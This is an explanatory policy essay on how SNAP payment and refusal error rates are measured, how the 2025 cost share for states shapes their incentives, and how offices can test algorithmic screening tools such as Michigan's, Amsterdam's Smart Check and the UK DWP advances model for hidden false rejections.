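States draw a separate sample of refusals, closures and suspensions for the case and procedural error rate. USDA counts an error if the decision was wrong, if the notice was unclear, inaccurate or late, or if the state didn't follow the required procedure. The national rate was 44 percent in fiscal year 2022. FRAC gives 43.81 percent for 2024, and in early June 2026 it expected the 2025 figure by the end of that month.

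eCFR's *Review of negative cases* sets out how a reviewer judges a refusal. The reviewer reads the case record and checks whether it supports the reason in the notice. If it doesn't, the reviewer may contact the household or someone else who can confirm the facts. A refusal is invalid if the reviewer can't verify the specific reason that the state gave. Suppose the state refuses Boyd's neighbor because of a missing payslip that is actually in her file. That is an error, even though she earns too much to qualify.

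Boyd's refusal, on the other hand, would probably pass. The office asked for her second payslip, she didn't send it, and the record supports the reason in the notice. The refusal could also pass if she had sent the payslip and software had lost it, because the record would still show a request and no reply, and a reviewer who relied on it would have no reason to call her.

USDA defines the rate as the share of refusals, closures and suspensions that have errors, not as a share of eligible people, and many of the errors may be bad letters about correct decisions. FRAC writes that a rate above 50 percent means that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of the eligible people, but that doesn't follow from USDA's definition.

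The earlier example of 1,000 applications shows how much these numbers can differ. The office refused or closed 460 applications, and 90 of those people were eligible. Sixty of the 90 had a real gap in their file, so a reviewer would accept those refusals. The other 30 had sent everything, and a reviewer who found their documents would count 30 wrong decisions. Suppose the office also sent late or unclear notices in 172 other cases. The case and procedural error rate would then be 202 out of 460, or about 44 percent, while the false rejection rate is 15 percent. The official figure would leave out two-thirds of the false rejections, and 172 of the 202 errors it included would be problems with notices.

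The rate is still useful, because a vague notice can cause a false rejection and a state with a very high rate clearly has something to fix. The Food and Nutrition Service lists rates of 82.30 percent for Georgia in 2024, 49.83 percent for Michigan and 28.85 percent for Arizona. USDA also reports the accuracy of the decision separately from that of the notice and the procedure, which is closer to what an applicant would want to know.

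States face weaker consequences for this rate. FRAC says a state above the national average has to submit an improvement plan. In 2018, Congress ended the federal bonuses that states could earn for good performance, including low error rates on refusals.

### What H.R. 1 charges the states

Until 2025 the federal government paid for all SNAP benefits, and a state with a high payment error rate faced only a limited penalty. The state owed money if its rate was very probably above 105 percent of the national rate for at least two years in a row. The penalty was 10 percent of the state's benefits multiplied by how far its rate exceeded 6 percent. For California in 2025, the penalty would have been about $62 million ($12.6 billion × 0.0493 × 0.10) if it had applied.

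The 2025 budget law, known as H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, keeps that penalty and adds a much larger charge. From fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, states will pay a share of all the benefits their residents receive. Bergh and Rosenbaum count how many states would fall into each band based on their 2025 rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band |
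|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to just under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 0% for now, later 15% | 6, plus Washington, D.C. |

California's share would be about $1.9 billion a year, some 30 times the amount under the old formula. For 2028, a state may use its error rate from either 2025 or 2026. After that, the charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. The delay for states with the highest rates ends by fiscal year 2030, but until then a state can lose the delay by lowering its error rate. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent in a year and now faces a bill of roughly $100 million, which it would have avoided in 2028 by staying above 13.33 percent.

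A small increase in the error rate can move a state into a much more expensive band. Michigan's 2025 rate of 9.89 percent would cost it about $300 million. A rate 0.11 points higher would have put it in the 15 percent band and raised the bill to around $450 million.

A difference that small can easily come from which files the reviewers happened to draw. Bauer and Schanzenbach report that the standard error of a state's rate averages about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95 percent confidence interval is more than twice as wide as the two-point bands. Unlike the old penalty, the new charge doesn't allow for this uncertainty. A state with an average standard error would need a true rate of about 4.2 percent to be 95 percent sure of scoring below 6 percent, so cautious officials have a reason to tighten their checks well beyond the official target.

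Bauer and Schanzenbach go further and argue that a state's position in one year is a poor guide to its position the next. But in Corinth's figures, states' 2024 rates account for 76 percent of the variation in their 2025 rates, though Alaska's extreme rate in both years may explain part of that. The rates seem to distinguish very accurate states from very inaccurate ones, but they are too noisy to distinguish 7.5 percent from 8.5 percent, even though an increase from one to the other doubles a state's bill.

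### Why a state might prefer Boyd to Hale

It is tempting to conclude that a state can always improve its payment error rate by enrolling fewer people. Corinth shows that this is wrong. Suppose a state pays *T* dollars in benefits with *E* dollars of errors, so its rate is *E*/*T*. A new household would receive *B* dollars, with an expected error of *e*. The rate falls if

(*E* + *e*)/(*T* + *B*) < *E*/*T*, or equivalently *e*/*B* < *E*/*T*.

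Enrolling a household lowers the state's error rate when the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the current rate. A household with a large benefit and simple finances therefore lowers the rate. Corinth points out that these households include some of the neediest people who aren't yet enrolled, such as those who clearly qualify for a high benefit.

People whose income is hard to verify can have the opposite effect. Imagine a small state with 1,000 eligible households, each due $300 a month. Nine hundred are like Boyd, who has one employer. The state has a 15 percent chance of getting her benefit wrong by $100, so her expected error is $15, or 5 percent of her benefit. The other hundred are like Marcus Hale, who has two part-time jobs and a bicycle-repair business. He has a 40 percent chance of a $120 error, so his expected error is $48, or 16 percent. (Assume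 that errors in each direction are equally common, so the average payment stays at $300.)

| | Benefits per month | Expected errors | Payment error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 enrolled | $300,000 | $18,300 | 6.10% |
| 11 people like Hale drop out | $296,700 | $17,772 | 5.99% |
| All 100 people like Hale drop out | $270,000 | $13,500 | 5.00% |
| Nobody drops out, but Hale's expected error falls to $40 | $300,000 | $17,500 | 5.83% |

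With everyone enrolled, the state has to pay 5 percent of benefits, or $180,000 a year. If 11 eligible people like Hale are not enrolled, it pays nothing. But the last row shows that the state could keep everyone enrolled and get the same saving by calculating Hale's benefit a little more accurately. Corinth's result therefore doesn't predict that states will turn people away, because they could also train staff or confirm wages with employers.

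An extra document request can do both at once. If Hale sends the document, his expected error falls. If he doesn't, his case drops out of the calculation. The payment error rate improves either way. A reviewer would also accept the decision to refuse him benefits as valid, because he didn't send what the office asked for. Neither official rate would show that an eligible person had lost his benefits.

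Corinth's condition also gives an approval threshold like those in the last section. Suppose an applicant has a probability *p* of being eligible, and the state pays every eligible person the right amount. If the applicant is ineligible, the whole benefit counts as an error, so the expected error is 1 − *p* of the benefit. Approving the applicant lowers the state's error rate only if 1 − *p* is below the current rate. To lower a rate of 10 percent, the state should approve people only when *p* is above 0.90, which treats one wrongful approval as nine times as bad as one wrongful rejection. At 6 percent, the threshold rises to 0.94 and the ratio to almost 16.

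So the more accurate a state becomes, the more approving a doubtful applicant worsens its payment error rate. Approving Hale would lower the rate in Alaska, where it was 23.15 percent in 2025, but raise it in nearly every other state. Software that learned to minimize the rate would adopt this ratio without anyone choosing it.

For people already on the program, the formula instead slightly favors overpayment. Overpaying a household by $100 adds the same error as underpaying it by $100, but it also increases the total benefits that the error is divided by. In a state with a 10 percent rate, Corinth calculates that a $100 underpayment raises the rate as much as a $122 overpayment. An overpayment of up to $58 even lowers the rate slightly, because reviewers ignore the error but count the extra benefits. States can't legally pay the wrong amount on purpose, but a caseworker who is unsure between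 two amounts would help the state's error rate by choosing the higher one. Corinth suggests removing this quirk by dividing errors by the correct benefits instead of the benefits paid.

The cost share also gives states a simpler incentive to pay less in benefits. If a state pays 10 percent of benefits, Boyd's $300 costs it $30 a month even when the amount is correct.

### What happened to caseloads

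The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, even though unemployment rose slightly. Many critics blame the cost share, so Corinth tested whether caseloads fell more in states with more to gain from a lower error rate.

The law's temporary rules made a comparison possible by giving states different incentives. States with error rates between 6 and 13.33 percent had a strong reason to lower them in fiscal year 2026, because that year's rate could reduce their bills for both 2028 and 2029. States below 6 percent had less to gain. States above 13.33 percent had a reason to stay there, since a high rate would delay their first bill. Corinth grouped states by their 2024 rates because officials didn't yet have the 2025 figures.

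| Payment error rate in 2024 | Incentive to lower it | States | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker | 8 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | 33 | −10.3% |
| Above 13.33% | None, for now | 10, including D.C. | −7.2% |

Caseloads did fall more in the middle group, but Arizona, where the caseload fell by 50 percent, accounts for a good part of the gap. Without Arizona, the group's average change is −9.0 percent. Corinth then compared the groups month by month, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends, and found no statistically significant differences. Giving larger states more weight made the pattern disappear or reverse. Grouping states by their 2025 rates led to the same conclusion.

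This is good evidence that states didn't cut their rolls in proportion to what they stood to gain. It is much weaker evidence that the law had no effect, because a comparison between states couldn't detect every state becoming stricter after July 2025. H.R. 1 also expanded work requirements and restricted eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers, which may have affected the groups differently.

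States may not have behaved according to Corinth's categories either. Georgia's error rate was above 15 percent in both years, so it had no immediate financial reason to lower it. Yet Bergh and Rosenbaum report that the state now requires most households to prove their eligibility twice as often. Officials there may have been preparing for 2030, when the delay ends. If other states in the same group did the same, the comparison would understate the law's effect.

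A caseload total also can't show who left. If a state enrolled another hundred people like Boyd and lost a hundred like Hale, its total wouldn't change. Corinth's own formula predicts that kind of change in the mix of recipients, so a better test would compare people with steady wages and people with irregular income within the same state.

### Whether to keep the penalty

Bergh and Rosenbaum, of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, want Congress to delay the cost share for every state and eventually repeal it. They argue that it creates a financial risk for a state when it pays an eligible family but not when it refuses the same family. Their main example is Arizona, which laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded much more paperwork. Some applicants reported needing a signed statement from someone who could confirm that nobody else lived in their home. Others had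 all their papers but couldn't get through on the phone for the required interview. The state has since dropped the general requirement to prove who lives in a household.

Arizona had set a goal of getting below 6 percent, according to Corinth, so the new charge very likely influenced its paperwork rules. It is harder to tell how much of the 50 percent drop those rules caused, because the layoffs and the other parts of H.R. 1 also made benefits harder to get or keep.

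Defenders of the charge argue that states had little reason to be careful while the federal government paid for their mistakes. Angela Rachidi makes this argument in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, where Corinth also works. Rachidi says that overpayments hurt poor households too, because states can recover the money by reducing later benefits. However, less than 20 percent of overpaid money is ever recovered. Delaying the charge would mean accepting an error rate of about 10 percent.

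Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies were responsible for more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023, so states could fix much of the problem. People like Ethel Griffin, whom Texas billed for its own caseworker's mistake, would benefit from more accurate decisions.

But this is an argument for accuracy, and a wrongful refusal is inaccurate too. Rachidi doesn't explain why a state should pay for giving Boyd $100 too much but not for wrongly giving her nothing. Congress could correct this and keep the charge by counting the benefits that eligible people lost through wrongful refusals as part of each state's errors. USDA would first need a better measure, because the case and procedural error rate counts faulty letters as errors but leaves out many refusals of people who qualified.

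Congress had not settled the dispute when Rachidi wrote in September 2026. The House had passed a farm bill that kept the charge, and the Senate had failed to pass one that would have delayed it. States were already adapting. Corinth cites a survey in which 74 percent of 39 state agencies said they had revised their interviews and added probing questions. The 2025 rates are weak evidence of whether these changes work because, as APHSA (2026) points out, they mostly reflect how states operated before the law.

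### What Michigan's case reader looks for

Michigan's AI case-reading tool is part of the state's response to H.R. 1. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told state senators that staff can review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. News From The States reports that the tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, can scan every case before the money goes out and direct staff to those with "the highest likelihood of resulting in a payment error rate." A separate tool reads payslips and other documents and enters the data, which staff can then verify.

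Knezek also said that one- and two-person households have the most errors, while larger households have the largest errors in dollars. The group the software should check first depends on whether the state wants to reduce the number of errors or their dollar value. Suppose a person living alone has a 20 percent chance of an $80 error, and a family of five has a 10 percent chance of a $400 error. Checking people who live alone would find twice as many errors per case. But the family's expected error is $40, compared with $16, and the payment error rate is based on dollars. Software designed to lower that rate would therefore send more families to extra review, where they would have to answer more questions and perhaps wait longer.

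Knezek added that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud." That is a different goal from reducing payment errors, since most of those errors are honest mistakes. Software that treats discrepancies as fraud can lead to wrongful accusations, as Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system did.

The department's spokesperson, Erin Stover, said that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions and that the tools only flag discrepancies. But the choice of what to flag still affects which cases staff review. The specialist decides what to do about Hale's file, but because the software flagged it, she will spend her afternoon on it instead of on somebody else's refusal.

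As Knezek described it, the tool checks payments, so it has nothing to check when an applicant is refused. Michigan could use similar software on refusals. Before a notice goes out, the program could search the file for the document listed as missing, and a specialist could review every match. Nearly half of the state's sampled refusals, closures and suspensions contained some fault in 2024, so it would probably find many to correct. But those corrections wouldn't reduce its $300 million bill unless the people they helped happened to have simple finances.

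### Paying a vendor from savings

A government can also use a contract to set how much each kind of error counts. Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a system called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors can ask Medicare to approve certain treatments in advance, and WISeR uses AI to evaluate their requests. As in SNAP, the reviewer can refuse a treatment that Medicare should cover or approve one that it shouldn't.

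The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about WISeR. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, say that records EFF released earlier show delays, refusals of care, administrative chaos and reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the program and is in a legal dispute with the government, so its summary is one side's reading of the records. Reports of harm also don't show how often WISeR refuses necessary care, or whether it does so more often than human reviewers would.

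How a government pays the company that reviews requests can matter as much as how well the software reads them. Suppose a government pays a vendor 10 percent of the money saved by refusing requests (these terms are invented, not WISeR's). If each treatment costs $5,000, the vendor earns $500 for each refusal, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. It earns nothing for approvals, so a vendor that cared only about money would refuse every request.

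The government could charge the vendor a penalty, *K*, for each wrongful refusal that is discovered. Let *p* be the probability that the patient qualifies and *v* the share of wrongful refusals that are discovered. Refusing then pays only if $500 is more than *p* · *v* · *K*. If the government thinks a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful approval, it wants the vendor to approve whenever *p* is above 0.25. If every wrongful refusal is discovered, a penalty of $2,000 achieves this, because 0.25 × $2,000 is $500. If only one wrongly refused patient in ten appeals and wins, and nobody checks the rest, the penalty has to be $20,000.

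A benefits office that paid for screening software in this way would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse. A doctor whose request the vendor refuses knows the rules and has a reason to appeal. But if Boyd gives up after a letter about a missing payslip, the benefit she doesn't receive looks like a saving, and the vendor collects its share.

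## Testing a system for burdens on vulnerable applicants

A government can penalize wrongful refusals only if somebody discovers them, and an office's ordinary records don't reveal most of them. SNAP reviewers interview households receiving benefits, but they check refusals mainly by reading the file. Teresa Boyd's file shows a request for a payslip and no reply, as would the file of someone who earned too much and stopped answering.

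### Why false rejections stay hidden

Appeals reveal only a few of these cases, and those few aren't typical. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the office refused or closed 460, and 90 of those applicants were eligible. Suppose 6 of those 90 are the only applicants who appeal, and 5 of them win. The head of the office could count 5 wrong decisions out of 460 and report an error rate of about 1 percent, while a critic could count 5 out of 6 and report 83 percent. The true rate is about 20 percent, which nobody could calculate from the appeals alone.

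Formal legal challenges are even more selective. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions about jobs, credit, government benefits and other matters. The challengers succeeded in 102 of the 120 that had ended. Few people go to court with a weak case or without help, so this 85 percent success rate doesn't show how often algorithmic decisions are wrong. Challengers who never got access to evidence about the system succeeded in only 1 of 11 cases, though Stewart thinks this gap also reflects which cases reach court. Boyd would lack such evidence too if a program lost her payslip, because she would learn from the letter only that the payslip was missing.

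Surveys can miss the same people. The German federal trial included LeistungsLotse, an online service for housing-benefit applications in the town of Nettetal. BMDS reports that 180 people visited it, 137 used its functions, 54 registered and 18 submitted an application entirely online.

Some of the other 162 visitors may have been advisers or people wondering whether they might qualify, and others may have finished on paper, so they weren't all failed applicants. The 54 who registered are a better starting point. Of these, 36 didn't submit online, though some of them may have found out along the way that they earned too much.

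A satisfaction survey of the 18 who finished would leave out the 36 who did not. If all 18 gave the service 5 out of 5 and the others would have given it 2, the office would report a perfect score when the true average was 3. In another pilot in the same trial, citizens gave the application tool myo formfix 4.77 out of 5. That is a good score, but it is much more informative if the office also knows how many people gave up before they could be asked for a rating.

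### A test in six steps

An office can find the missing cases only if it starts looking before the software goes live. The costs below are invented and assume that staff time costs $40 an hour.

The first step is to measure the existing process for a few months. The office records how many requests it sends, how long people wait and how many drop out, separately for each group it is worried about. This shows which burdens caseworkers were already causing, but it can't isolate the software's effect, because unemployment or the rules may change at the same time. The main ethical limit is privacy, so the office should collect only what the test needs. If this takes an analyst 100 hours, it costs $4,000.

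Next, the office runs the program on every new file without showing caseworkers the results or sending applicants letters based on them. A second reviewer then examines a sample of files without knowing the program's result or the caseworker's. The sample should include files on which the two results matched, since the program and the caseworker may have missed the same gap. If the reviewer finds that 450 of 600 sampled files are complete, and the program flagged 54 of those 450, the false deficiency flag rate is 12 percent.

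Silent running measures the program's errors but not how applicants respond to a letter. It also raises an ethical problem if the program finds a payslip that the caseworker overlooked, because withholding that finding would harm the applicant to protect the experiment. Someone should therefore save both results for the study and then correct the file before a refusal goes out. At 15 minutes a file, the second review costs $6,000.

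If the error rate is acceptable, the office can test how the flags affect applicants. It sends most flagged applicants the usual letter but randomly selects one in five to skip it. A caseworker who doesn't know about the flag reviews the files of those who skip the letter. She still applies every legal requirement and asks for any document she finds missing. Because the selection is random, a large enough difference between the two groups can be attributed to the flag.

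Suppose that after 60 days the office has paid 65 of every 100 applicants who got the letter and 75 of every 100 who did not. Audits find that 62 of the 65 and 69 of the 75 were eligible. So for every 100 flagged files, the letters stopped payments to 3 ineligible people and 7 eligible ones. Even ignoring their cost, the letters are worth sending only if a false acceptance is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false rejection.

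This experiment is fair to the people who skip the letter because they get the process everyone had before. The people who get the letter face a greater risk, so the office should give them a phone number and time to correct mistakes. It should also keep files with signs of a stolen identity out of the lottery, because organized criminals could exploit it. If 200 people skip the letter, an extra half hour of staff time for each costs $4,000 in total, and six more wrongful approvals at $900 each cost $5,400.

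The fourth step is to audit a random sample of refusals and closures, including withdrawn applications. The auditor has to find out whether the person qualified, not just whether the paperwork supports the refusal. She might ask Boyd's employer to confirm Boyd's wages. This is the only step that directly estimates how many refused people were eligible, which the official case and procedural error rate doesn't measure. The office should promise not to use the audit to build fraud cases and should reopen every case it got wrong. At two hours each, 400 audits cost $32,000.

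Fifth, the office contacts people who dropped out and asks them why. An audit might show that Boyd was eligible, but the office would have to ask her to learn that she had lost the password to the payroll website.

How the office finds these people affects what it learns. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a Reddit forum to recruit 10 people who had dealt with SNAP and been refused at least once, then interviewed them on Zoom. Nine had a bachelor's or professional degree, and the 10 rated their digital literacy at 4 out of 5 on average. Recruiting this way was reasonable for a study of how people might use a chatbot, but an office that did the same would mostly miss people who struggle with online forms.

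Jo and colleagues also kept their sample small because talking about a refusal can add to a person's shame. An office should make participation voluntary and use interviewers who have no power over benefits. It should also try letters, phone calls and visits, because people who didn't answer the original request may not answer an email either. If each interview takes 90 minutes of staff time and comes with a $20 payment, 100 interviews cost $8,000.

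Finally, the office needs rules for stopping the test if it does too much harm. It has to write them before the first letter goes out, because managers who have spent a year on a project will be reluctant to stop it. The office might pause the letters if the program flags more than 5 percent of complete files, or if the letters cause more than 3 percent of eligible people to drop out. The rules should also name the person who can pause the letters.

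Checking the results too often makes false alarms more likely. If each week's result has a 5 percent chance of looking bad by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10 independent weeks is about 40 percent. The office can limit itself to two or three scheduled formal checks, with a stricter standard for the early ones. It shouldn't wait for statistics when something has plainly gone wrong, such as the program losing a whole day's uploads. Following the rules may mean giving up software the office has already paid for.

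### What to count

Six measures cover most of the burden. The office should calculate each one separately for each group of applicants, because the overall average can improve while one group does worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False deficiency flags | Complete files that the program flags, divided by all complete files | Reviewers may misjudge which files are complete |
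| Requests per approved application | Requests sent to approved applicants, divided by approvals | It falls when people with many documents drop out |
| Applicant hours | Time spent finding papers, traveling, phoning and replying, from a short survey or diary | People who gave up are the hardest to ask |
| Days to payment | Days from filing to the first payment | It leaves out eligible people who never get paid |
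| Drop-out after a request | People who don't finish within 60 days of a request, divided by everyone who got one | Some of them learned that they didn't qualify |
| Reapplication within 90 days | People who apply again after a refusal or closure, divided by everyone refused or closed | A low rate may mean that people were ineligible or that they lost hope |

Suppose an office approves 100 applicants, 80 of them after one request each and the other 20, who have records like Marcus Hale's, after two each. The average is 1.2 requests per approved application. If half of those 20 drop out before approval, the average falls to 1.11, and the office appears to have made applying easier. The drop-out measure would show that 10 applicants had left the process.

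For days to payment, the office should report the wait for the tenth of applicants who wait longest as well as the median, and list separately the people who still have not been paid after 90 days.

Reapplications are easy to count and can reveal false rejections. If the office refuses someone in March for a missing payslip and approves the same person in May on the same facts, the March refusal was probably one. But a simple count would also include people who did not qualify until May, so someone has to compare each person's two files.

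### Finding vulnerable groups without data on them

Many offices don't know which applicants have a disability, struggle with the official language or have no computer. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had this problem when it tested a fraud model for unfair treatment. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of people answered the optional question about it. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test.

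The reason for such a rule is sound. If 60 percent of applicants answer a question about disability and 10 percent of those say yes, the true share of disabled applicants could be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent, depending on how many of those who didn't answer are disabled. But refusing to analyze incomplete data leaves a possible harm unexamined, and the people who skip optional questions may be the ones who find forms hardest.

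A small survey with a high response rate is more useful than a large one that most people ignore. During the audit of refusals, the interviewer can ask applicants about disability, language and internet access, explain why she is asking, and store the answers where caseworkers can't see them. She can get answers only from the people she reaches, but she can try much harder to reach each of 400 people than the office can with 40,000.

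The file also contains clues to an applicant's difficulties, such as a request for an interpreter, a paper form, photos from a phone, or the number of documents the office asked for. These clues are imperfect, since someone may fill in an English form with a cousin's help, and a young programmer may send a paper form out of habit. But they often describe the difficulty better than a legal category would. If people asked for 12 documents drop out far more often than people asked for 4, the office can fix that without knowing anyone's health or ethnicity.

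Staff can test for the software's own errors without using personal data. They can photograph the same invented payslip with a new phone and an old one, translate it, or crumple it, and see when the program stops recognizing it. This can't show which applicants give up after receiving a letter, but it costs little and puts no applicant at risk.

Neighborhood statistics are a last resort because they make it hard to tell why applicants were refused. If refusals are more common in areas where many people speak another language, the cause may be language, poverty, or a local office with too few staff.

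### How many refusals to audit

Suppose an office audits 400 randomly chosen refusals and finds that 60 of them, or 15 percent, were wrong. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* cases, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 400, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 11.5 and 18.5 percent. That is precise enough to tell whether the office has a serious problem.

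An audit of 400 refusals isn't precise enough to compare groups. If 40 of the 400 people have a disability, and 6 of their refusals were wrong, the error rate is 15 percent, the same as for the full sample. But the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from 4 to 26 percent. Even if the audit found that 30 percent of their refusals were wrong, twice the rate for everyone else, the difference would be barely statistically significant.

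An office that cares about a small group should therefore deliberately sample more of that group's cases. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 200 cases, which would cost $16,000 to review at two hours each. The office must then give these cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate, because they are overrepresented in the sample.

The people auditors can't reach may cause a larger error than the sample size does. Suppose the auditors settle only 300 of the 400 cases and find 45 wrong refusals, which is also 15 percent. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from about 11 percent, if the other 100 refusals were all correct, to 36 percent, if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but tracking down another 50 people would improve the estimate more than adding 50 easy cases.

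The result is also a share of refusals, not of eligible people. If the office refused 460 people and 15 percent of the refusals were wrong, it wrongly refused 69 people. If it correctly approved 510, the false rejection rate is 69 out of 579 eligible people, or about 12 percent.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took several of these steps with Smart Check, an algorithm that flagged social assistance applications for investigation. The city spent three years developing it, according to openresearch.amsterdam, and wanted to find more unlawful applications while investigating fewer people without cause.

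The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes the design of Smart Check, which used 15 data points covering such things as a person's address, housing, income, assets and previous benefits. The city trained it on past applications. The system labeled each new application as worth investigating or not, and listed the data behind the label. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed an investigation, a second carried it out, and a third person in another department made the decision. Staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation, and the city trained them not to trust the label too much.

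In late 2021, the team presented Smart Check to a council of citizens and interest groups that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop. It argued that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that using so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. The team removed variables that could lead to discrimination but continued the project.

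Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that Amsterdam's early tests of its model found biased results and that the city then revised it. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth. The city was right to compare the model with the existing process, because caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate. But removing a variable such as age doesn't remove its influence, since housing and previous benefits can reveal much the same thing.

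The live pilot began in April 2023 and ran until July or August (the city's two accounts differ). Its goals were to detect more unlawful applications, reduce false positives, reduce bias and make the process easier to explain. The city reported that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center says some biases remained, including one against women. Both findings can be true if the pilot found differences between groups but couldn't establish that the model had caused unfair treatment.

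Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. But Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had followed the project at the team's request, advised the city in early November 2023 to end it. He argued that the software would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the team hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

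That month the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, stopped further development because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on April 17, 2024.

Smart Check's evaluation counted wrongly flagged people, which many evaluations don't. But none of its four goals covered how many documents those people had to find, how much longer they waited or how many gave up. If an eligible person withdrew rather than face an investigation, the count of wrongly flagged people might not reflect it.

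The alderman's condition also required proof that there was no discrimination, which no test can provide, whether it is a pilot of a few months or an audit of 40 cases. An office would do better to decide in advance how large a difference between groups it will accept and how many cases it needs to detect a difference of that size. De Zwart's argument doesn't depend on certainty, because even a modest risk is a good reason to stop if the benefit is small or unproven.

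When the city stopped using the software, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate by themselves. The city's own analysis had found their choices less equal than the software's on most characteristics, so the city should keep testing the human process the same way it tested the software.

### The UK's fairness analyses

Universal Credit is the main UK benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP's model scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and it estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that.

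Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released the analysis after a freedom-of-information request and said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP promised to publish such analyses after a committee of MPs criticized the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning.

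The assessment DWP published in July 2025 compares how often the model referred each group and how often staff refused the referred requests. Each figure in the table is relative to a comparison group: people aged 35 to 44, UK nationals, single claimants, or people who reported no illness.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refuse a referred request |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
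| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (could be chance) |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, but very few of them can claim Universal Credit, so the figure is unreliable.

DWP considers a result good when both figures for a group are above 1 or both are below 1. A higher referral rate is therefore acceptable if staff also refuse a higher share of the group's referred requests. By this test, the results were good for couples and people who reported an illness, but not for some age groups or for non-UK nationals. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, kept the model running and said it would retrain it.

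This test doesn't measure how often the model refers someone whose request staff then approve. That can be worked out from the same ratios. Let *a* be a group's relative likelihood of referral, *c* its relative likelihood of refusal after a referral, and *x* the share of referred requests that staff refuse in the comparison group. The group's relative likelihood of being referred and then approved is

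*a*(1 − *cx*)/(1 − *x*)

DWP gives the ratios but not *x*. If *x* is 30 percent, people aged 55 to 65 are about 3.3 times as likely as people aged 35 to 44 to be checked and then approved. That figure is at least 2.8 whatever *x* is. On the same 30 percent assumption, couples are about 10 percent more likely than single claimants to be checked and then approved, even though DWP rated their result as good. The real figure for couples could be higher or lower, depending on *x*.

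DWP also says that the model is about three times as good as a random sample at finding fraud. This comparison doesn't show how many honest people the model refers. For example, if staff would refuse 3 percent of a random sample, they would refuse about 9 percent of the referred requests, and about 91 of every 100 people referred would have done nothing wrong.

DWP did look at one burden, delay. The median delay was one day for people whom the model referred and staff then approved, and zero for people who faced no fraud check. That is reassuring, though a median can't show whether some people waited two weeks. The figure also excludes everyone whom staff refused. DWP counts each of those refusals as a correct referral, so the model's record improves when an employee wrongly refuses an honest person who can't find a document.

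The design has some strengths. DWP mixes a random sample of low-risk requests with the high-risk ones and doesn't tell employees which requests the model referred. This should reduce automation bias. A refused applicant can ask for an advance again, and their main benefit claim continues. But the low-risk sample only helps find fraud that the model missed. It doesn't help find honest people whom staff refused.

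DWP could find those people fairly cheaply. In December 2025 it told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. An audit of 400 of these rejections would estimate the share that were wrong to within about 3.5 percentage points, if that share is near 15 percent. DWP's *Background information and methodology note unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* describes specially trained staff who already review random samples of benefit cases every year, so the department has people with the right skills.

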